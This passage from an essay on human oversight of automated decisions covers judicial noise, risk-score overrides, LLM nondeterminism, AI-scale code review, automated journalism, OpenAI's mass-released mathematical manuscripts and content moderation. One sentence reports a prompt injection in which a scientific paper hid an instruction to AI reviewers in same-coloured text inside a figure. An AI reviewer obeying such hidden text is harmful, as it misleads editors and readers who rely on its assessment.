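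The audit covered a single company, but judges vary by a similar amount. Next Big Idea Club's summary of *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

Variation is harder to measure in ordinary work because usually only one person decides each case. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) therefore compares officials' approval rates across many cases. American immigration offices often assign asylum cases at random, so officials in the same office who hear many applicants from the same country should receive a similar mix of strong and weak cases. If their approval rates differ widely, the officials are the likely reason.

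The researchers analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, along with decisions at two levels of appeal. In one regional office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from zero to 68 per cent, depending on the officer. Colombians in the Miami immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another. Success also varied with the judge's gender and previous career, and with the quality of the applicant's lawyer.

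These figures do not show which judge was right. If 40 per cent of the Colombians deserved asylum, one judge granted it far too often and the other far too rarely. But an agency that compares its software with human officers should not assume that the officers would have agreed with each other.

People can learn to agree more. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Daniel Ho, 2017) describes a randomised trial with food-safety inspectors in King County, Washington. For over four months, half of the inspectors visited restaurants and other food businesses in pairs, recorded violations separately, and then discussed their differences. The pairs disagreed 60 per cent of the time, although both inspectors had seen the same conditions. Weekly meetings produced training and written guidance on the hardest points.

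Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff from both groups carried out alone. Peer review increased the number of violations recorded by 17 to 19 per cent and appeared to reduce the differences between inspectors. The extra violations do not prove greater accuracy, since inspectors could all have become too strict. Still, the trial suggests that reviewers become more consistent when they regularly compare their answers on the same case, and officers who approve files alone never do this.

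### When people may override the machine

Human approval can make decisions more or less consistent, depending on the process it replaces. If officers used to decide claims without help, a shared recommendation may make their decisions more similar. If software used to decide alone by a fixed rule, requiring officers' approval introduces variation.

In the benefits agency example used earlier, officers correct 40 per cent of the system's wrong decisions and wrongly override 1 per cent of its right ones. If these chances are the same for every officer and every claim, two officers who review the same claim will reach different outcomes 48 per cent of the time when the system was wrong (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) and about 2 per cent of the time when it was right (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). Over a year, the outcome of about 29,000 claims would depend on which of the two officers opened the file, compared with none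 under the software alone. The number would be smaller if officers tended to catch the same errors.

Overrides in practice also follow patterns. American courts have adopted risk scores partly to standardise decisions, but Stevenson and Doleac (2018) note that the effects depend on how judges use them. Qualitative studies reviewed in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that some court staff use the scores in hearings more than others do.

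Kentucky uses a points table to estimate whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. *Who decides* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version introduced in March 2011, which had twelve questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a previous felony conviction added one. A total of 13 or less meant low or moderate risk, and 14 or more meant high risk. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money for bail, but judges could still demand it.

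*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared decisions before and after the law, using high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as a control group. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received bail without a money condition at similar rates. The recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

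Most of this gap came from differences between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often, and when Albright accounted for each judge's response, the gap shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. So a judge could treat everyone in his own courtroom alike while the state as a whole became less equal. Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely to receive lenient bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, there would still have been a gap of 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

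Part of the change may have come from the law's other requirement, that judges consider the risk levels. In a later version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates that judges had already consulted them in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off. Albright attributes this increase to judges expecting less blame for a defendant's later crime if they had followed a recommendation. If some judges felt better protected than others, the same advice would affect them differently.

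In Virginia, a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies recommended alternatives to jail or prison for those below a cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges gave an alternative to 44 per cent of defendants for whom the score recommended one, and to 16 per cent of those for whom it did not. They also built their own prediction of reoffending, and found no evidence that judges were noticing risks the official score had missed.

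Age made more difference. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older defendants with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines. Among defendants with high scores, Black defendants were about 3 percentage points less likely to avoid jail or prison than similar white defendants.

The leniency towards young people follows a long tradition. Youth counts towards prison in the score because young people reoffend more often, but many judges treat it as a reason for mercy because young people are less mature. Making judges follow the score would therefore reduce variation, but it would also settle a moral question about which cases are alike. According to the published version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper (2024), strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but increased sentences for the young. The racial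 gap has no comparable justification. An agency can't distinguish leniency towards the young from racial disparity by counting total overrides, so it also needs to compare groups and ask officers for their reasons.

### Do machines give the same answer twice?

Kentucky's points table always gives the same total for the same answers. Similar people can still receive different recommendations, since a defendant with 13 points gets the lenient one and a defendant with 14 does not. But the cutoff is the same for everyone, and anyone can check it.

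Large language models are less predictable. They write text by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, which is a word or part of a word. A setting called "temperature" controls how random each choice is. Developers can set it to zero so that the model always chooses the most likely token. In theory, the model should then give the same answer to the same prompt every time.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent an openly available model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer.

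The cause is how servers do arithmetic. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds up long lists of numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and so change the rest of the answer. The researchers rewrote the calculations to keep the order the same. All 1,000 answers then matched, though the model ran more slowly.

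A model has more chances to diverge between runs in a long answer than in a yes-or-no decision, but short answers vary too. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Berk Atil and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight standard tasks, with settings meant to make the output identical each time. Accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent from one run to another.

Prompt changes and model updates can have larger effects. Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that changing a prompt's format, such as its spacing and punctuation, could move one small model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. It answered correctly 84 per cent of the time in March 2023 and 51 per cent in June. All these models are old, and the largest figures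 are extreme cases, so the results are a poor guide to how much a current model would vary on benefit claims.

An agency can measure how consistent its own system is by running 1,000 old claims twice, running them again with the same facts in different words, and repeating the test before each update. This takes fairly little work because the agency only has to count how many answers changed, not decide which are right. If a model approves a borderline claim in 70 per cent of runs, taking the majority of five independent runs raises the chance of approval to about 84 per cent. This reduces random variation, but if the claim should have been rejected, it also makes the wrong decision more likely.

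### What consistency costs

For decisions about amounts of money, there is a simple formula for the trade-off between consistency and accuracy. Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of errors around that average, measured by the standard deviation. The average of the squared errors is then:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the agency's officers underpay claimants by 20 on average, with noise (standard deviation) of 30. Their mean squared error is 400 + 900, or 1,300. Software with the same bias and no noise has an error of 400. But if the software underpays everyone by 40, its error is 1,600, and the officers do better. Removing noise reduces the error only if any increase in squared bias is smaller than the variance removed.

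A consistent fault produces the same error in every case it applies to. It is usually easier to trace and repair than scattered errors, but until someone repairs it, a wrongly refused claimant gains nothing by applying again, whereas a claimant wrongly refused by one human officer might succeed with another.

This problem grows when many organisations use the same system. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the people who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, all five refuse one such applicant in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If they all use the same model and threshold, all five refuse one in ten. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so none would notice the difference in its own audit.

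*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) measures this effect by dividing the rate at which every decision-maker fails the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. In the example, the ratio is 10,000. In tests on standard datasets, models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. When models for different tasks shared a base model, the results were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. Buying from a different supplier may therefore help less than it appears to, especially since the language models used as judges in an earlier example repeated most of another system's confident mistakes.

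Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when it is better than the alternatives. In their model, two firms hire one after the other from the same group. If both use the same ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the list, even if the order is wrong. If the second firm makes its own, slightly less accurate ranking, it reassesses the people the first firm passed over. Under some conditions, the two firms together hire better people this way, although each would do better with the shared algorithm if it were hiring alone. This is a mathematical result about a simplified market, and it does not show how often the problem occurs in practice.

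Human approvers at different firms could restore some of this variety if they have their own information, such as from an interview. If they mostly accept the shared score, the same people will still be refused by every firm.

### The case for an exception

Some people object to perfectly consistent decisions for a different reason. Green describes the dilemma of officials such as judges and welfare officers, who must treat everyone by the same rules and also respond to each person's circumstances. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), Reuben Binns defends human involvement on the ground of individual justice, the idea that each case deserves a decision on its own merits. The argument can be set out in five steps:

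1. A just decision takes account of every fact that properly bears on the person's case.
2. Rules use facts that somebody chose in advance, and trained models generalise from past cases.
3. Nobody can foresee every fact that might matter, so some people will have a relevant fact that the system ignores or misjudges.
4. It takes human judgement to recognise such a fact and decide how much it should count.
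5. Somebody must therefore be able to depart from the system's answer.

Suppose a claimant misses a deadline because she is caring for her dying father. The rule allows late claims only when the claimant herself was ill. An officer can see that the reason for the exception applies to her, while a program that follows the rule will refuse her claim.

The third step is hard to deny. The fourth is more open to dispute now that language models can read the claimant's letter and weigh facts that no programmer listed. Binns's argument could still hold if a just decision requires someone who can take moral responsibility for the exception, but that is a further claim about justice, which better software would not settle. The first step is also less obvious, because an officer who hears the whole story may be swayed by how well the claimant tells it, whereas a fixed rule protects people who tell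 theirs badly.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it shows only that somebody must be able to make exceptions, not that an officer must approve all 1,000,000 claims. Selective review or appeals could make that possible. Appeals are a weak guarantee if few people use them, so the agency would also need to find unusual cases itself, perhaps by sending an officer every claim that includes a handwritten explanation.

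Green replies that discretion can also introduce new inconsistency and bias, as the racial gaps in Kentucky and Virginia suggest. The officer who makes an exception for the grieving daughter may not make it for someone she finds less sympathetic. Yet banning exceptions would make every gap in the rules permanent. In his response to the asylum study, described in WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, the immigration-law scholar Stephen Legomsky cautioned against drastic remedies and argued that people may sometimes have to accept inconsistency. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also rejected quotas for judges and recommended better training and more independent appeals.

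A sensible middle position is to let officers depart from the system's result but require them to record which fact it missed and why that fact should change the result. A colleague could check the fact, and the agency could compare how often each officer makes exceptions and for whom. If thirty officers each excuse a late claim because the claimant was caring for a dying relative, the agency can add that exception to the rule, and the next claimant in that position will get it whichever officer she has.

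Requiring written reasons also has drawbacks. Officers may copy a stock phrase, or avoid the paperwork by no longer making exceptions. If they only have to explain departures from the system's answer, accepting it becomes the easier choice, which strengthens the tendency Albright describes. The agency could reduce this pressure by also asking officers to explain a random sample of the decisions they accept.

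## What happens when there is too much to read before publication?

Reviewing cases, comparing officers and writing down reasons all take time. At five minutes per item, reviewing 1,000,000 items takes about 83,000 hours. A reviewer working 1,600 hours a year can check 19,200 items, so 52 full-time reviewers would need about a year to check the million, whether the items are benefit claims or news stories.

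Suppose a publisher's output triples while its review staff grows by half, to 78. The reviewers can cut the time per item from five minutes to two and a half, or they can keep to five minutes and have 1.5 million items still waiting at the end of the year. The last of those items won't come out for another year.

Items also arrive unevenly, so a publisher in a hurry needs spare capacity. For a single editor, if items arrive at random and review times vary randomly around an average, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

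average wait = average review time × share of time busy ÷ share of time free

If an editor takes five minutes per item and is busy 80 per cent of the time, items wait 20 minutes on average. At 95 per cent the average wait is 95 minutes, and at 99 per cent it is more than eight hours. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits, but they also rise steeply as the team nears full capacity. A benefits agency can often tolerate a day's delay, while a news story may be worthless by then.

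The publisher has one more choice, which is to release some items unread.

### A company with too much code to review

Software companies have met this problem early, because AI systems can write code faster than programmers can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling code changes per engineer with the help of AI. Developers submit each change for review before it joins the product, and a colleague's sign-off is a form of per-case approval.

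By April 2026, the company's developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing changes. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

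The percentages hide how much the total had grown. For every 100 changes before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards, which gives roughly these numbers:

| What people did with the change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

People did more careful reviewing than before, if comments are a sign of care, but the number of changes nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month while silently approving twice as many. Since most of the extra changes were approved silently, some of those approvals were probably nominal, though a silent approval may also follow a thorough reading of good code.

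The company's quality measures did not get worse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and soon after an AI-written change, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects, breakdowns and code that will be hard to maintain. The old reviews may have added little, or the damage may take longer to appear, and there is no way to determine which from this study. It also covers only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

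The company had drifted from approving each case towards reviewing only some. It started routing changes through AI review and automatic approval only late in the period. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without a person, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

AI reviewers do not seem to remove the pressure of having too much to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of a growing volume of code. Its interviews suggest that developers turn to AI because they are already overloaded with reviews. Of those who receive AI comments on code they are reviewing, 89 per cent check whether the comments are valid, which adds to their work.

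Writers can also manipulate an AI reviewer. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a scientific paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The publisher retracted the paper after someone found the instruction.

### The Associated Press stops checking each story

The Associated Press (AP), an American agency that supplies news to other publishers, began automating its reports on companies' quarterly earnings in 2014. Its reporters had written about 300 of these stories a quarter. Software from Automated Insights took figures from Zacks Investment Research, a financial data supplier, and put them into sentence templates.

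At first, AP editors read every automated story and reported mistakes so that the software company could correct the patterns. In October 2014, AP began releasing stories without a person reading them. By January 2015, it was producing about 3,000 a quarter, according to *AP's 'robot journalists' are writing their own stories now* in The Verge.

Checking 3,000 stories at five minutes each takes 250 hours, which is less than a full-time editor works in a quarter, so AP could have afforded to keep doing it. But companies report their earnings in the same few weeks, so stories would have waited in long queues for review while investors wanted the news within minutes.

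AP's guide *The Future of Augmented Journalism* (Marconi and Siegman, 2017) says that the error rate in these stories fell while output rose more than tenfold. This is plausible, because software doesn't mistype figures or confuse two columns. But it is AP's own claim. A measured error rate depends on how hard people look for errors, and many of the extra stories were about small companies that few people follow.

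In July 2015, an automated AP story wrongly reported that Netflix's share price had fallen by 71 per cent since the start of the year, although the shares had more than doubled in value. Netflix had just split each share into seven. If a share doubles in value and then splits into seven, each new share is worth two-sevenths of the old price. Software that does not allow for the split would calculate that as a 71 per cent fall.

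An editor who followed Netflix would have stopped that story at once. The editors who checked stories in the summer of 2014 would have been less likely to prevent it, because the fault appears only when a company splits its shares. A trial period of per-case approval works well for finding common faults in a new system, but it gives little information about faults that only an unusual event triggers, even if editors read every word.

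### A podcast with a different script for each listener

AP's stories had a fixed form, and editors could check each figure against a table. Editors at The Washington Post had neither advantage with "Your Personal Podcast", which the paper launched in December 2025. AI writes a script from the paper's articles, and synthetic voices read it. Listeners choose the topics, the hosts and the length.

Software that picks four stories from 50 can make 230,300 different selections, and changing the hosts or the length adds more versions. Bailey Kattleman, The Washington Post's head of product, also planned to let listeners ask follow-up questions, according to Michigan Public's *Is The Washington Post's new AI podcast a hallmark of the future?* (2025). An editor could not approve those answers in advance because they would depend on what each listener asked.

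The Post did test samples. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, cites an internal summary showing that more than two-thirds of the test scripts failed a check against the newspaper's standards. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reports that between 68 and 84 per cent of scripts failed in three rounds of tests.

Testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, so these figures overstate the share with definite errors. Even if half of the failures were only doubtful, about a third of the scripts would still have had definite errors. After the launch, staff found invented and misattributed quotations, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the paper's own position.

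Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* reports that a spokesperson declined to discuss internal conversations. According to TheWrap, the Post replied that it fully launches such products only if they succeed with customers, and that it had clearly labelled this one as a beta, or test version. A note in the app advises listeners to check what they hear against the original articles.

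That is a reasonable defence of a button that doesn't work, but it is weaker for an invented quotation, because the person who supposedly said it never agreed to take part in a test. Following the advice to verify would also require listeners to read the articles, which many of them presumably chose a podcast to avoid.

The tests did what a sampling audit should do, showing at little cost that the system often failed. The weak point was system approval, where the newspaper went ahead despite a failure rate it would hardly accept from a reporter. The decision might have been different if the newspaper had set a maximum failure rate before the tests and given an editor the authority to enforce it.

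The newspaper could also have changed what it asked people to approve. Suppose it publishes 200 articles a day and has the AI write one short spoken summary of each. At five minutes per summary, editors could check them all in about 17 hours of work a day. The software could then arrange the approved summaries in any order a listener liked. Listeners would lose the follow-up questions and some of the smooth conversation between hosts, but an editor would have checked every sentence about the news.

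### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had produced. They form 372 groups of related results and claim full or partial solutions to open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

A specialist may need far longer to check a proof than the model took to write it. If each manuscript takes 20 hours to check, the whole collection takes 14,440 hours, or a year's work for nine full-time reviewers. In practice, the review would be even harder to arrange, because each paper needs one of the few people who know its subject. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had noted that such research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

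OpenAI had a computer check part of the collection instead, using Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a mathematical statement and its proof precisely enough for a program to check every step. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

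People checked much less when OpenAI published 722 AI-generated math manuscripts. The company consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the results, but its announcement does not describe a human review of each manuscript. A person edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that this was to make it more readable.

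OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing the proofs in some. It said its own audit had found the problems, but outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

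Three withdrawals and 14 revisions out of 722 come to about 2.4 per cent, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody had drawn a random sample and most of the manuscripts had hardly been read. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 papers in his field. He thought seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

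The share of false results also depends on how many problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Suppose it solved 300 of them and wrote convincing but false proofs for 2 per cent of the other 3,700. Then 74 of its 374 apparent solutions, or about one in five, would be wrong. The 300 and the 2 per cent are invented, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the actual results to be correct or repairable. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs, and has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

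Even when a computer checks a proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the one in the paper. In September 2026, OpenAI published a claimed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof did not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Even so, a reader who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof would have been relying on a written argument that the computer had not checked.

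A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI added six papers, totaling 465 pages, about four-dimensional shapes. The Lean proof covered only the papers' central claim and took a different route to it, as explained in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

OpenAI also tried human review before release. In October it announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced of the proof before releasing it. The committee published the manuscript after about a month of criticism.

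The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* argues that the delay did harm because the company's claim circulated while nobody outside the committee could examine the evidence. The post is hostile to the whole project, but this point is good, since holding back a manuscript protects readers only if the publisher also holds back the announcement.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, suggested releasing the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. That seems the best option for the October collection. It would have delayed some correct results, but specialists would have had fewer than half as many results to deal with at once, and a much better reason to read them. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group opposed to commercial AI in the field, called the release a show of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians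 did not ask for this’*. Others were delighted, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who said the release marked the beginning of a new era.

### Summaries that no editor sees

An editor's approval can also come too early, before software rewrites the text. In December 2024, Apple's phones used AI to shorten notifications from news apps. One summary, shown under the BBC's name, said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC had not reported that he had. Its editors could approve their own article but had no control over the summary Apple's software made from it. After more false summaries and complaints from news organisations, Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

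The journalists' union at Politico, an American news organisation, had a contract that required the company to give notice before introducing new AI tools and to maintain human oversight of their use in newsgathering. Politico published AI-written live summaries of political events without editorial review, and offered subscribers an AI tool that generated policy reports. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract, rejecting its argument that the live summaries were not newsgathering.

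Both organisations put speed ahead of review, but different people could object. The BBC could only complain to another company about its product, while Politico's journalists had an enforceable written promise. That promise protected readers only because the staff had bargained for it.

### Moderating millions of posts

Social media companies publish what their users write and usually check it afterwards, if at all. TikTok said in August 2025 that automated systems find and take down more than 85 per cent of the posts it removes for breaking its rules.

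Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (January 2025) that it had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. If each check took five minutes, reviewing a million removals a day before they took effect would require more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days.

EU law requires large platforms to report on their moderation, including the error rates of automated tools. In early 2026, the European Commission said that users had challenged about 165 million decisions since 2024 through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30 per cent. As with insurance appeals, this success rate does not show how many of the unchallenged decisions were wrong.

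The error rates platforms report need the same caution. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts automatically and 100,000 of the removals are wrong. If one in ten of the wronged users complains and 80 per cent of those win, the platform reverses 8,000 removals. If it counts only reversals as errors, it will report an error rate of 0.8 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. The reported rate also excludes harmful posts that the platform failed to remove. Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect their figures in a common format, which makes them easier to compare, but counting complaints still doesn't give the error rate that a random audit would.

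In spring 2020, YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home because of the pandemic and let software remove more videos without human review. Removals rose from about 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from about 25 to 50 per cent.

YouTube had also chosen to be stricter, so this was not a clean test of software against people. It could have set the software to remove fewer videos, but it said it preferred removing some harmless ones to leaving more harmful ones online.

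### Judging the system instead of the post

That choice is a good example of what the legal scholar Evelyn Douek has in mind in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). She argues that lawmakers and critics tend to think of a moderator as a judge who applies a rule to one post, and so try to improve moderation by giving users better appeals. Her reasons for rejecting this picture can be put as follows:

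1. Platforms make so many decisions that careful individual review can reach only a tiny share of them.
2. Most outcomes follow from earlier choices, such as how certain the software must be before it removes a post, or how many reviewers read a given language.
3. Those choices trade one kind of error against another, and no setting avoids both.
4. Somebody who reviews single posts afterwards cannot see or change those choices.
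5. Regulators should therefore examine how a platform designs and runs its system.

She proposes, among other things, that platforms separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth and lobbying, record how they make decisions, and publish yearly moderation plans along with reports on whether they followed them. She also wants platforms to study complaints in groups to find common causes. In the terms used for the benefits agency, she wants more aggregate oversight and system approval, and less faith in per-case review.

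The first objection is that a high average accuracy does not make up for the wrong done to a person whose post is removed by mistake. A small business that wrongly loses its account is not helped by a report that 98 per cent of suspensions were correct. Douek does not propose abolishing appeals, so the disagreement is partly about where to spend money. But a platform that takes her advice could easily come to see the harm to these users as acceptable.

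Single cases can also reveal faults in the system. In October 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian post that showed symptoms of breast cancer, although the rules allowed nudity for that purpose. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions, found that the software had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in the picture. It recommended better detection of text in images, and Meta made improvements. These helped many other posts, but they happened only because the board asked why the mistake had occurred and Meta was willing to act on the answer.

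A third objection is that companies could satisfy a systemic regulator with paperwork. Meta or TikTok would write the plans and supply most of the figures, and either could write a good plan and still moderate badly. Outside auditors who draw their own samples would reduce this risk, but they would need access to removed posts, including private ones, which raises privacy concerns.

Douek's argument is most convincing for choices that affect millions of posts at once, because no number of appeals can settle where a threshold should be. It is less convincing for rare mistakes with severe consequences for one person.

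It also applies less well to publishers that create their own material. Facebook can't decide how many posts its users will write tomorrow, but The Washington Post chose to produce a separate script for each listener, and OpenAI chose to release 722 manuscripts on one day. A publisher of this kind that says it has too much to read can always publish less.

### Why corrections arrive too late

If a benefits agency wrongly refuses a claim, it can usually reverse the decision and pay the arrears, because the decision exists in one place. A publisher can correct its own page, but not the copies. AP's customers may print its stories within minutes, and readers repeat what they remember. If 100,000 people read a false story on the first day and 5,000 people read the corrected version later, at least 95,000 of the first day's readers have not seen the corrected version.

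Other authors may also build on a published error. OpenAI keeps earlier versions of its manuscripts public when it issues a correction, but a mathematician who downloaded a paper on 6 October may not know about the withdrawal on 7 October. The wrong sign had already spoiled two other papers in the same collection.

Publication errors often harm someone other than the publisher or reader. A refused claimant gets a letter and can appeal, but nobody notified Mangione that thousands of phones might be showing a false report about him. Shareholders can be in the same position. In *Capital Market Effects of Media Synthesis and Dissemination* (2018), Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu found that AP's automated stories increased trading in the companies they covered, although the figures were already public. So some investors will presumably act on false automated stories too.

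The people harmed by a mistake may never see it, and readers who do see it may not know it is wrong. Scott Maier (2007), in *Setting the Record Straight*, asked people named as sources in American newspaper stories whether the stories were accurate. They identified factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the newspapers had corrected fewer than 2 per cent of these. Sources can be wrong about what counts as an error, and some of the mistakes were small. But a newspaper that counted only its corrections would have missed nearly all the errors its sources identified.

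Professional reviewers miss errors too. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers to find references to articles that do not exist. About 1 in 277 papers published in the first weeks of 2026 had at least one such reference, compared with 1 in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch. Editors and expert referees normally review papers before publication, yet these references got through. An editor could have caught each one by looking it up, but few people check every reference in a paper that otherwise looks sound.

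Topaz's team could examine so many papers because software can quickly compare a reference with a database. No such database exists for quotations in a podcast or the meaning of a news summary. To estimate how often these quotations and summaries are wrong, a publisher has to pay people to compare a random sample with the original sources. They have to finish within hours for the result to help people who are still reading.

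## Who answers for a wrong decision?

When Apple's software put a false news summary under the BBC's name, a misled reader could have complained to either company. A refused claimant can be just as unsure who is responsible when dealing with a single agency. Suppose the imaginary benefits agency refuses a woman's claim because its software read her rent of 830 as 330. A supplier wrote the software, a committee authorised it, a manager decided how many errors to tolerate, and an officer may have approved the refusal, so each can blame the others.

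Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, discusses this question as the problem of "many hands". He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a boss. The consequences can be as mild as bad publicity, since a forum such as an ombudsman often has no power to punish.

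This definition excludes transparency and control on their own, though both are often mistaken for accountability. An agency that publishes its error rates is transparent, but it is accountable for them only if a particular body can question it. A manager who sets rules and gives orders has control, but she may never have to justify them.

It also helps to keep accountability apart from three other things people may mean when they ask who is responsible:

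- Causing the error is a matter of fact. A smudge and a weakness in the software caused this one, and the officer, if there was one, failed to catch it.
- Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. The law can sometimes place it on an organisation even if nobody there was careless.
- A remedy puts things right for the claimant. She gets her benefit, the arrears, and perhaps compensation for the rent she could not pay.

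The agency could pay her the arrears without explaining what went wrong, or its director could resign in front of a parliamentary committee while she is still waiting for the money.

### A name on the decision

Accountability is probably the best argument for per-case approval. If an officer approved the refusal of a claim, a tribunal can ask her what she saw and why she agreed, and her employer can retrain or discipline her. If the software decided alone, nobody considered the claim, so nobody can explain their reasoning. Bovens regards individual accountability as morally the most adequate way to assign blame, because each official answers for what she did and cannot hide behind the organisation.

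Officers who expect to answer for their decisions may also check them better. In an experiment reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 2000), participants were less prone to automation bias when told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The result supports approval by a named officer if the agency asks her about accuracy, but she has a reason to check less if it asks only about delays.

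An officer can sign off on a decision without properly reviewing it. A Cigna doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not have explained the refusal to the patient. According to Leiden University (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink groups the EU AI Act's requirements for effective oversight under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. These are also a good test of whether an officer can fairly answer for a decision. If any of them is inadequate, the officer's approval is only nominal and mainly protects other people from blame.

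### Blaming the nearest person

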